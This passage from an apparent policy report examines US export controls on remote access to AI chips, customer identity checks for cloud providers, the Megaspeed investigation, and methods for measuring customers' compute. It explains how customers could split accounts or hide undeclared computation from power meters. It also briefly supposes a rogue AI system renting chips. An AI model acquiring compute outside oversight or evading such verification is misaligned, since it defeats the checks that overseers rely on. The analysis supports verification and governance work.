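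It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing capacity of all its customers. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would require a licence if their capacity is combined, but not if each tenant is counted separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity.

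The rule combines a threshold in TPP, which measures computing capacity, with a test of who the customer is. The training thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 instead count the operations in a training run, so a provider has to find out what the customer did. The cutoff of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of that size would take just over two years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, and more than six years at a third of full speed.

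The two measures can also rank customers in opposite orders, since BIS's description of the threshold includes no minimum period of use. Both customers in this comparison are Chinese companies running their chips at a third of full speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

| Customer's rental | Total operations | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | Above the EU's 10²⁵ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s for one day | About 5 × 10²² | Yes | No |
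| 700 H100s for three years | About 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes, if all in one training run |

The second customer performs nearly a thousand times as many operations, but only the first rental requires a licence.

The capacity test would be easy to cover in a provider certificate. An officer could sign a statement about it from a list of tenants, their headquarters locations and the chips assigned to each, without knowing anything about the jobs. For the same reason, the statement would provide little information about training.

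### Existing customers and exceptions

Some data centers were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". For an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years, losing access to the next generation could be worse than a fine. A separate 30-day provision protects certain shipments that were already on their way.

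The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS does not consider these to pose the same threat to national security. An operator that relies on this exception needs some basis for believing that 5,000 chips are ranking videos and not training a language model, a problem that the capacity test avoids.

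A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will divert chips elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips there without a licence if the supplier meets reporting requirements. That exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must still comply with section 744.24 if it rents 1,000 H100s to a company from Beijing.

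### What exporters and operators have to state

The rule provides no standing certificate or other form for an operator to declare that it has checked its customers and found no covered customer above the threshold. Statements to the government come mainly with a licence application, and lying in one violates export law.

Private paperwork will probably grow faster. When a data-center operator buys chips, the seller's duty depends on what it knows about the operator's tenants, so the seller has good reason to ask for a written statement about them before shipping. The operator, in turn, has reason to ask each tenant where its ultimate parent is based. These statements would pass between companies, and BIS might see them only in an investigation.

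An earlier rule from 2026 relies much more directly on certificates. Since January 15, BIS has reviewed licence applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. This policy covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 (BIS, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports that applicants must provide certifications on several matters, including customer checks and safeguards on remote access. The text in the Federal Register requires the chips' final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use.

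| US export rule | Status | Statement required | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rescinded, never enforced | Certificate that the buyer will not transfer chips, or rent them out, beyond listed places | Buyer, in certain transactions |
| Chip licences for China, January 2026 | In force | Certifications on US supply, independent testing, customer checks and remote access | Licence applicant |
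| Remote-access control, November 2026 | In force | Licence application, if a covered customer is above the threshold | Exporter, or operator after a change of use |
| Five-country requirement, November 2026 | In force | Monthly reports, if relying on the exemption for US-headquartered companies | Exporter or other supplier |

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the monthly frequency. The two sets of certificates cover where computing capacity may go and how the recipient controls access to it. None of these statements gives BIS information about what a customer trained.

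### Objections to the rule

A limit of 760 H100s looks low next to a campus with a million. BIS chose it because, it says, this much capacity can train or run advanced models, which could then support weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation. A cluster of this size probably could not train the largest current models, since it would take years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But useful models need far less computation. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A cluster of 760 H800s could do that in about five months.

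BIS's legal authority is more contestable. Congress gave it power over exports, reexports and transfers, and BIS said for years that renting out computing was none of these. It now calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves. BIS's argument is strongest for chips that have not yet shipped, because the government can attach conditions to an export before it happens. It is weaker for chips that an operator received lawfully in 2024 and has rented to the same Chinese customer ever since. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of such earlier arrangements as "significant but contestable".

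Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first asking for comments, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also directed the work. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The agency that must answer operators' questions about linked data centers apparently did not draft the definition, though this does not by itself make the rule unlawful.

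Enforcement will depend heavily on operators outside the United States. To find a violation, BIS must learn which companies rent capacity in a foreign data center, how much they rent and where their parent companies are based. An operator with a profitable Chinese tenant has little reason to volunteer that information. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it has threatened import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and export bans on individual companies.

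Those threats matter in Southeast Asia. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects counting on Chinese AI companies are now at risk. Singapore's government said it did not condone using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, and that it was consulting affected companies (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026).

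### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, would directly address BIS's authority over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to items subject to the export regulations. BIS could then require a licence for the access itself, even if nobody had shipped a chip. That would include access to chips in American data centers, which the November rule appears to leave out.

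The Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsored the Senate version, S. 3519. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It does not appear to have received either, so for now it imposes no duties.

Critics of the November rule can cite the House vote and argue that Congress would not need to grant BIS this power if BIS already had it. BIS can reply that the bill concerns access itself, while its rule still regulates chips. A court would probably have to decide which is right, unless the Senate acts first.

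Opponents of the bill worry that it would burden American companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the bill would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but expects it to limit innovation in the United States too. These effects would depend partly on how broadly BIS defined a cloud service. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects the bill to affect data-center operators and technology platforms as well as cloud companies, and advises them to prepare for stricter customer checks and records of individual transactions.

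A narrow definition would cover only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did. It might miss managed training services, in which the customer uploads data and receives a customized model without controlling a chip. A broad definition could cover anyone who sends a question to a chatbot, because the same kind of chip produces the answer. AI companies would then have to check the nationality of ordinary users. The November rule raises a similar difficulty because it applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power. If a Chinese company buys enough chatbot answers to keep 760 H100s busy, the operator has to decide whether it is selling computing power or only the results of computation.

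## Identifying the customer and who stands behind it

Under the November 2026 export rule, a data-center operator's duties depend on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the operator has to identify that parent. An officer signing a provider certificate would also have to do this first. In 2023 Egan and Heim adapted a banking procedure for this purpose, but it is still a proposal that no US rule in force requires cloud companies to follow.

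### The identity check, step by step

The provider first decides which customers are large enough to check. It usually learns of a big order well before the customer starts using the chips. As Egan and Heim point out, a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, and the customer has to reserve scarce chips in advance.

The customer then supplies much the same information it gave its bank: proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, its articles of association, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and every beneficial owner, the provider also collects aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. It compares all this with government registries at home and abroad.

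Tracing the customer's owners is the hard part. Egan and Heim use the same test as Commerce's 2024 proposal, a 25% stake or substantial control, and include indirect stakes. Somebody who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has an indirect stake of 30%, and so counts as an owner. Five investors with 20% each do not count on ownership alone, even if they always act together. Egan and Heim expected some help from a Treasury rule requiring companies registered in the United States to report their owners from January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider that wants to know who owns a Delaware shell company mostly has to ask the company.

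Next, the provider screens the names against restricted-party lists. These include the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names companies that suppliers need a licence to ship controlled goods to. Egan and Heim also propose that providers look for warning signs, such as money from an unclear source, large data flows to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. A customer that could not explain its funding might lose access.

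The provider asks what the computing is for and whether anyone else will use it. A general answer is enough at this stage, and the provider records it as the customer's claim. The provider then watches for changes, such as a contract amendment that goes well beyond the stated project or usage that looks like training when the customer declared inference.

The provider keeps records of the customers it refuses as well as those it accepts, since a refused customer may try another provider. If a customer fits one of the government's high-risk profiles, the provider reports the customer, and the government could order the provider to pause or end the service. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity would also make it harder for a rogue AI system to rent chips.

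### Why Egan and Heim leave small customers alone

Egan and Heim would initially set the threshold at about the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached it then. They estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a customer training at that scale could afford the paperwork. They accept that much smaller models can be dangerous, including specialized ones that might help someone design a biochemical weapon, but they would leave those risks to other safeguards. They think that monitoring everybody who trains a model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

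They also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. For those in between, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer on course to reach the threshold in 90 days would set off the first warning on day 45 and the second on day 72. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity check.

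This timetable doesn't suit today's largest clusters. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a customer using the whole Abilene campus at a third of full speed would set off the two warnings about 12 hours apart. Nobody can trace a chain of shell companies in that time, so such customers have to be checked before they sign a contract.

The threshold would also need frequent revision, as Egan and Heim recognized. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which Abilene could perform in under three hours at full speed. Better algorithms have also made it possible to train capable models with fewer operations. DeepSeek's V3, by most measures a stronger model than the original GPT-4, took roughly a sixth as many, so its developer could have rented the chips without reaching the proposed threshold.

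Customers can evade a fixed threshold by splitting up their activity. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers made several smaller ones instead, and Congress made this "structuring" a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts. A provider can look for accounts with the same owner or source of payment, but it cannot see what the customer rents from other providers unless they share information, which antitrust law may restrict.

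Egan and Heim recount that regulators largely did not enforce banks' reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that banks reported little until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim therefore want regulators to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations, and suggest paying whistleblowers.

### Objections to broad identity checks

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require a foreign student on a free trial to prove their identity but would exempt OpenAI because it is a US company. Egan and Heim would do nearly the opposite, checking OpenAI and ignoring the student. They differ partly because Commerce was also trying to catch hackers, who may need only one server. Egan and Heim suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks on ordinary cloud accounts and thorough ones above the threshold.

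Broad checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They argue that a high threshold would limit the cost, because it would affect only a few customers of a few rich providers. The point about providers has weakened since 2023, because some large suppliers are now new companies with little or no compliance staff. But a start-up cloud with one enormous customer can reasonably spend a lot on investigating it.

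Customers may also object on privacy grounds. Egan and Heim expect a backlash against any rule that exposes a developer's confidential work, which they compare to the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI, but they say the provider would need only its own billing figures, not the customer's code or data. This does less to protect the people behind the model, whose home addresses and identity numbers the cloud company would keep on file. A high threshold would at least keep the number of these people small.

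The third worry is competitiveness, since customers who dislike the checks could move to a foreign cloud. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could ultimately threaten to withhold chip exports from allies that do not adopt matching rules. The November 2026 rule has already made leaving less advantageous, at least for large Chinese customers, because foreign operators with US-controlled chips now also have to ask about customers' parent companies.

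### When the customer is a reseller

A reseller might rent 10,000 chips under one account and divide them among five customers, or pass them all to one. The provider sees that the reseller has a real office and a clean record, but may never learn which developers are using the chips.

Egan and Heim propose that the provider look into anyone to whom its customer sublets capacity. Much of this depends on the contract, in which the provider can require the reseller to name every large sub-customer, run the same identity checks on them, report changes of ownership, and ask permission before anyone sublets the capacity again. The provider can also reserve the right to inspect the reseller's files and cut off access to the chips. Resellers have a commercial reason to resist naming their customers, since the provider could then approach those customers directly.

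The provider can itself check company registries, the source of payments, the locations of log-ins, and whether the machines are still in its racks. A payment from a company that appears nowhere in the contract would be a good reason to ask questions. But all the log-ins may come through the reseller's network, and the provider doesn't see the invoices the reseller sends out. A contractual promise lets the provider sue if it is broken, but provides little evidence of who ran the job unless the provider uses its right to inspect.

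### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was an Nvidia customer that acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. It was also the compute provider for the companies that rented its machines, so one of its own officers would have signed any provider certificate.

US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed illegally diverted chips to China. They have not proved that it did, and no charges were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). On November 23, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, rather than a finding that any chips had moved (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*,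 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore is also investigating the company (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

Renting out chips in Southeast Asia to a Chinese company is different from shipping them to China, and US rules mostly allowed it until November 2026. The public evidence that Megaspeed rented out chips this way is much stronger than the evidence that it shipped them to China. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, identifies one of the largest customers as Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. BIS listed Apex along with Megaspeed. Alibaba disputes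 the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

The individual entries in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) show how many companies can stand between a chip and its user. In one, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips from Aivres, a Californian server maker. Another is an agreement with Apex for 2,248 "computing modules". The matching numbers suggest that Megaspeed wanted the servers for Apex, though Reuters did not draw that connection. At the usual eight chips per server, the order comes to almost 18,000 chips. If they were all in one data center, that would be more than 20 times the capacity at which the new rule requires a licence for a customer with a Chinese parent.

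Reuters could not establish which deals the companies completed, who ultimately used the computing power, or whether anyone obtained US licences where required. The records do not show chips reaching China.

### What Nvidia and the government knew

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The statement does not include their findings.

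Throughout this period, a supplier that screened Megaspeed or Apex against the Entity List would have found neither name. Commerce had suspicions in 2024 but did not list Megaspeed until late 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia told the Financial Times it had never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. BIS uses these letters to formally notify a supplier that it needs a licence for a particular customer. On that account, Nvidia knew from the records request that investigators were interested in Megaspeed, but the government had not told it to stop selling.

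Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers about Nvidia's review of whether the hardware had reached the destination and customer named in the sales paperwork, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Such a review can detect a missing server, but if the server was in Malaysia, as the paperwork said, it would not reveal that an unnamed company was using it remotely from China.

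Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, testified to two House committees in December. According to the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, or whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reported that Megaspeed's financial statements for 2024 listed seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Jensen Huang testified that Teter was responsible for customer checks. Delegating them is ordinary, but a chief executive who had to sign a certificate about Megaspeed would have had good reason to ask Teter for the answers.

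In a prepared statement, Jensen Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang later agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Meeks, as Gioino quotes him, did not attribute those chips to Megaspeed.

It is also unclear how well Nvidia's sales block worked. Teter dated his order to block Megaspeed to October 2025, four months later than the official timeline, and indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that distribute its products, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Megaspeed's records include a July 2025 order for $804 million worth of equipment from one supplier, Aivres, covering 249 systems with Nvidia's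 Blackwell chips. If Aivres delivered them, it may have done so without knowing about the block.

Gioino reports that US officials also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. China denies the accusation, and Reuters could not verify it. An identity check would have recorded her name and position, but no company registry would show whether she was spying for China.

### What a certificate would have had to say

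Suppose that, in mid-2025, the law had required an officer of Megaspeed to certify the company's business with Apex. The officer could easily have supported some of the statements from the company's own files, but others would have required a physical count or information that only Apex had.

| Statement in the certificate | Who could have vouched for it | Public evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
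| The customer is Apex, and its parent is Alibaba | Megaspeed, from the contract and company registries | Megaspeed's records name Apex as a customer, and Alibaba owns Apex |
| Apex is not on the Entity List | Anyone who checked the list | True until November 2026 |
| Apex has the use of a stated number of systems at named sites | Megaspeed | The records list agreements, but not which ones the companies carried out |
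| All the chips are still at those sites | Megaspeed, after a physical count | Under investigation |
| Nobody except Alibaba used the capacity | Apex or Alibaba | None |
| The capacity was for a stated purpose | Whoever ran the jobs | None |

The statement about the chips' location is the one most relevant to the criminal investigation, and in making it Megaspeed would have been certifying its own conduct. The company has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A regulator would want the count done by someone Megaspeed had not chosen, and would want to compare it with sales records from Nvidia and the server makers. The value of Megaspeed's purchases is also uncertain. A November letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) put them at more than $4.8 billion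 since June 2024, while a December letter to Nvidia from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and the Banking Committee gave nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025.

Identity checks would have let the officer name Apex and Alibaba, list the documents that supported those names, and state that Megaspeed had not checked who used the capacity after that. A regulator would then have known to question Apex. If a customer uses the chips itself, identity checks can establish who is responsible for the work, but they can't determine what the work is.

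## Measuring how much compute a customer has used

Once a provider knows who its customer is, it can work out how much computing the customer bought, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Billing records alone are enough to calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. To estimate the actual number, the provider must either assume how efficiently the chips ran or measure chip activity, network traffic or power. No law in force requires providers to count a customer's operations, and even the November 2026 export rule covers only capacity.

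### From chip-hours to operations

The basic formula multiplies four numbers:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilization

A chip's peak speed is the manufacturer's published maximum for a given number format. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, it is 989 trillion operations per second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so assuming 100% gives an upper limit on the compute the customer used.

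Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 120 days, or 10,368,000 seconds:

20,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 10,368,000 ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁶ operations

At 40% utilization, the total is much lower:

2.05 × 10²⁶ × 0.40 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The ceiling, about 2.1 × 10²⁶, is twice the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047. The likely figure is below the threshold, which the developer would cross at a utilization of about 49%.

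That is high but possible. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) describe 35–50% as the healthy range for training, but a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged only about 20% over two weeks. At 20%, the developer in the example would perform 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% just over 10²⁶. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports utilization from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of AI work.

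### What the provider can certify

A provider can certify the maximum compute a customer could have used, because it knows how many chips it supplied and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. How much the customer probably used also depends on utilization, the share of that peak speed the chips actually reached, which the provider may only be guessing. An officer could include this estimate in a certificate and state the assumed utilization, but could not vouch for it as they could for the maximum.

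The ceiling is enough for a small or short rental, because if a customer could not have reached 10²⁶ operations with everything it rented, no single training run on those machines reached it. The officer could sign that statement for 20,000 H100s rented for up to 58 days. For the full 120 days, the officer could say only that the customer had enough capacity to cross the threshold and that the provider does not know whether it did.

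The ceiling also depends on the number format, because an H100's peak doubles to 1,978 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If the developer trained entirely in that format, the ceiling would be 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and the officer could rule out that the developer had crossed the threshold only for the first 29 days. SB 1047 counted "integer or floating-point operations" of any bit length, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The provider usually can't tell which format a customer uses, so a cautious officer would assume the fastest one the chip supports.

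The compute total has to cover the whole rental, including renewals. The 20,000 chips can perform at most 5.1 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in 30 days, so a provider that certified each month separately could truthfully report four months below the threshold, even if the customer had used all four for a single training run above it. If the customer also rents from other companies, no single provider has the total.

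### How many chips it takes to reach 10²⁶

Heim and colleagues assumed 34% utilization when they estimated that 10²⁶ operations would take 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The formula gives a larger total for a cluster of that size:

60,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

With the 16-bit peak, about 38,000 chips are enough. The footnote with the estimate does not give a peak speed, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A provider that used 60,000 chips as its rule of thumb would miss a customer with 40,000 chips, who could cross the threshold in under three months.

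The same arithmetic shows a gap between the model and cluster thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047. A cluster below the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second can still train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in total if it runs for long enough.

| H100s in the cluster | 16-bit peak, operations per second | 8-bit peak, operations per second | Total in 90 days at 34% of the 16-bit peak |
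|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 38,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ | About 10²⁶ |
| 60,000 | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 102,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

The 38,000-chip cluster falls short of 10²⁰ in both formats, and the 60,000-chip cluster meets the test only if its owner counts 8-bit operations. SB 1047 referred to a cluster's "theoretical maximum computing capacity", which suggests using the fastest format, but did not specify a format. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. By that measure, the 38,000-chip cluster has a capacity of 1.5 × 10²⁰ and meets the test.

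Under SB 1047, an operator whose cluster fell below the capacity threshold would have had no duty to question its customers. The executive order's interim thresholds for foreign customers left a similar gap, because a training run had to meet both the total-compute and cluster-capacity thresholds to be covered. Lowering the cluster threshold could close most of this gap. To catch every run that reaches 10²⁶ operations within six months at 40% utilization, it would have to be about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 16,000 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic.

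### Comparing the bill with the developer's own count

A developer can calculate its training operations from the size of the model and its training data, without looking at the hardware. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 500 billion weights trained on 27 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the likely figure for the 20,000-chip rental. Developers in the EU may estimate their training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture, and must keep a record of the method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

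Baker and colleagues show how an inspector could compare such a declaration with the chip-hours used. The 20,000-chip rental comes to 57.6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a declaration of 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations would account for all of the chip-hours. A declaration of 5 × 10²⁵ would account for only about 35 million, leaving 22 million unexplained, enough for another 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

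The missing hours would not prove that the developer had hidden anything, because it might have run its chips inefficiently or left some idle. The inspector should assume a high utilization to avoid overlooking hidden work, but will then suspect more developers who have hidden nothing. If the inspector assumed 50% utilization and the developer had achieved 40%, about 11.5 million chip-hours would appear unexplained.

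The two counts can also differ because chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results in memory, and only one of the counts includes the repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. With the same proportion of repeated work, the chips in the rental example would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 8.2 × 10²⁵, which would put the customer above the threshold. A law that sets a threshold in operations should state whether repeated operations count.

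### Chip counters

A provider with access to readings from inside the machines can measure utilization without the customer's code. Nvidia's chips do most AI arithmetic in dedicated units called Tensor Cores, and a counter on each chip records the share of clock cycles in which they are busy. To calculate utilization, Pedersen and colleagues multiply that share by the chip's actual clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the Tensor Cores are busy in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilization is 40%.

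The Nvidia team compared this measure with the utilization that training software reported for 608 jobs in August and September 2025. Each job used between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 5 points among jobs with 768 or more chips. In the 20,000-chip example, an error of 5 points either way would put the total between 7.2 × 10²⁵ and 9.2 × 10²⁵, still below 10²⁶. The measure would give the officer much better grounds for stating a likely figure than assuming 40% utilization would.

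The counters also revealed mistakes in the developers' own figures. For one job on 288 chips, the training software reported a utilization of 54%, while the counters gave 26%. The software had overstated the number of operations about threefold because it mishandled the model's unusual design. Once the team fixed the error, the software's figure fell to 18%. A developer could unintentionally make the same mistake in a declaration to a regulator.

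But the counter registers a Tensor Core as busy whatever number format it is using. A GB200, a more recent Nvidia chip, has a peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and four times that in 4-bit. At 40% utilization, it could be performing anywhere from 1,000 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second, depending on the format. Developers do mix formats. For example, one of Nvidia's training runs on 6,144 GB200s used 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. To convert utilization into operations, the provider would need to ask the customer for the mix of formats or collect more detailed readings.

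On bare-metal machines, the provider may also have to rely on the customer to pass on the readings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would count the operations behind each intermediate result and attach a verifiable receipt. With these receipts, the officer could eventually get a total that doesn't depend on the customer's software.

### Network traffic

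A customer with 20,000 chips might be running one large job or forty small ones, and network readings can help establish which chips to count together. According to Heim and colleagues, regular traffic between two machines suggests they are working on the same job. Traffic to and from outside networks can also suggest machines elsewhere are taking part.

The volume of traffic is a poor measure of operations, however, because two models that need the same amount of arithmetic can exchange very different amounts of data. Assigning traffic to the right job can also be difficult. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, had switch readings that combined all the traffic in one section of the network. One job ran across two sections, but readings were available for only one of them. Another job shared its section with a smaller job, whose traffic inflated the larger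 job's figures. The network data had a resolution of 60 seconds, too coarse to capture the short bursts in which chips exchange results during training. The study did not convert traffic into operations, so it gives no error rate for the conversion.

### Power draw

A power meter needs no software on the customer's machines, and its readings are harder for the customer to falsify than a counter's. But converting electricity use into a number of operations is difficult.

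When the customer is honest and the chip is known, a chip's power draw tracks its utilization fairly closely. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) recorded almost 3,000 single-chip training runs on six chip models. For each chip model, they fitted a straight line that predicted power from utilization with an average error of around 10%. When they fitted separate lines for each number format and batch size (the number of examples a chip processes at once), the error fell to about 1%.

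A provider would have to reverse the calculation and infer utilization from power, which magnifies the error. On Nvidia's A100, the average error in predicted power was 11%, and each additional percentage point of utilization added only about 4.5 watts. If an A100 draws 300 watts, an 11% error is 33 watts, or about 7 percentage points of utilization. A chip can also draw a lot of power while doing very little arithmetic. With a batch size of one, utilization was below 1.3%, but the chips still drew around 60% as much power as with a batch size of 128.

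A dishonest customer can exploit the loose relationship between energy use and compute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work someone could hide from a perfectly accurate power meter. On the A100 they measured, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. An undeclared 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

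In their worst case, the customer declares 16-bit work that fills 42% of the chip's capacity. An inspector has to accept a power reading based on 2.19 picojoules per operation, because an honest job might cost that much. The customer does the declared work at 1.10 and spends the difference on hidden operations. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power frees up enough energy for hidden work equal to another 26% of capacity:

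0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The hidden work must also fit into the remaining 58% of the time. Since the chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, this limit is also 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the 16-bit peak. The customer could therefore hide more operations than the chip could perform by running 16-bit arithmetic at full speed the whole time. If a customer is willing to go this far, a power reading hardly lowers the ceiling calculated from the billing records.

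That figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every condition favors the customer at once. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, a cheating job that used the same amount of energy as an honest one hid work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity. If H100s behaved the same way, the customer in the 20,000-chip example could hide up to 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations (41% of the ceiling), which is more than the likely total for the whole rental.

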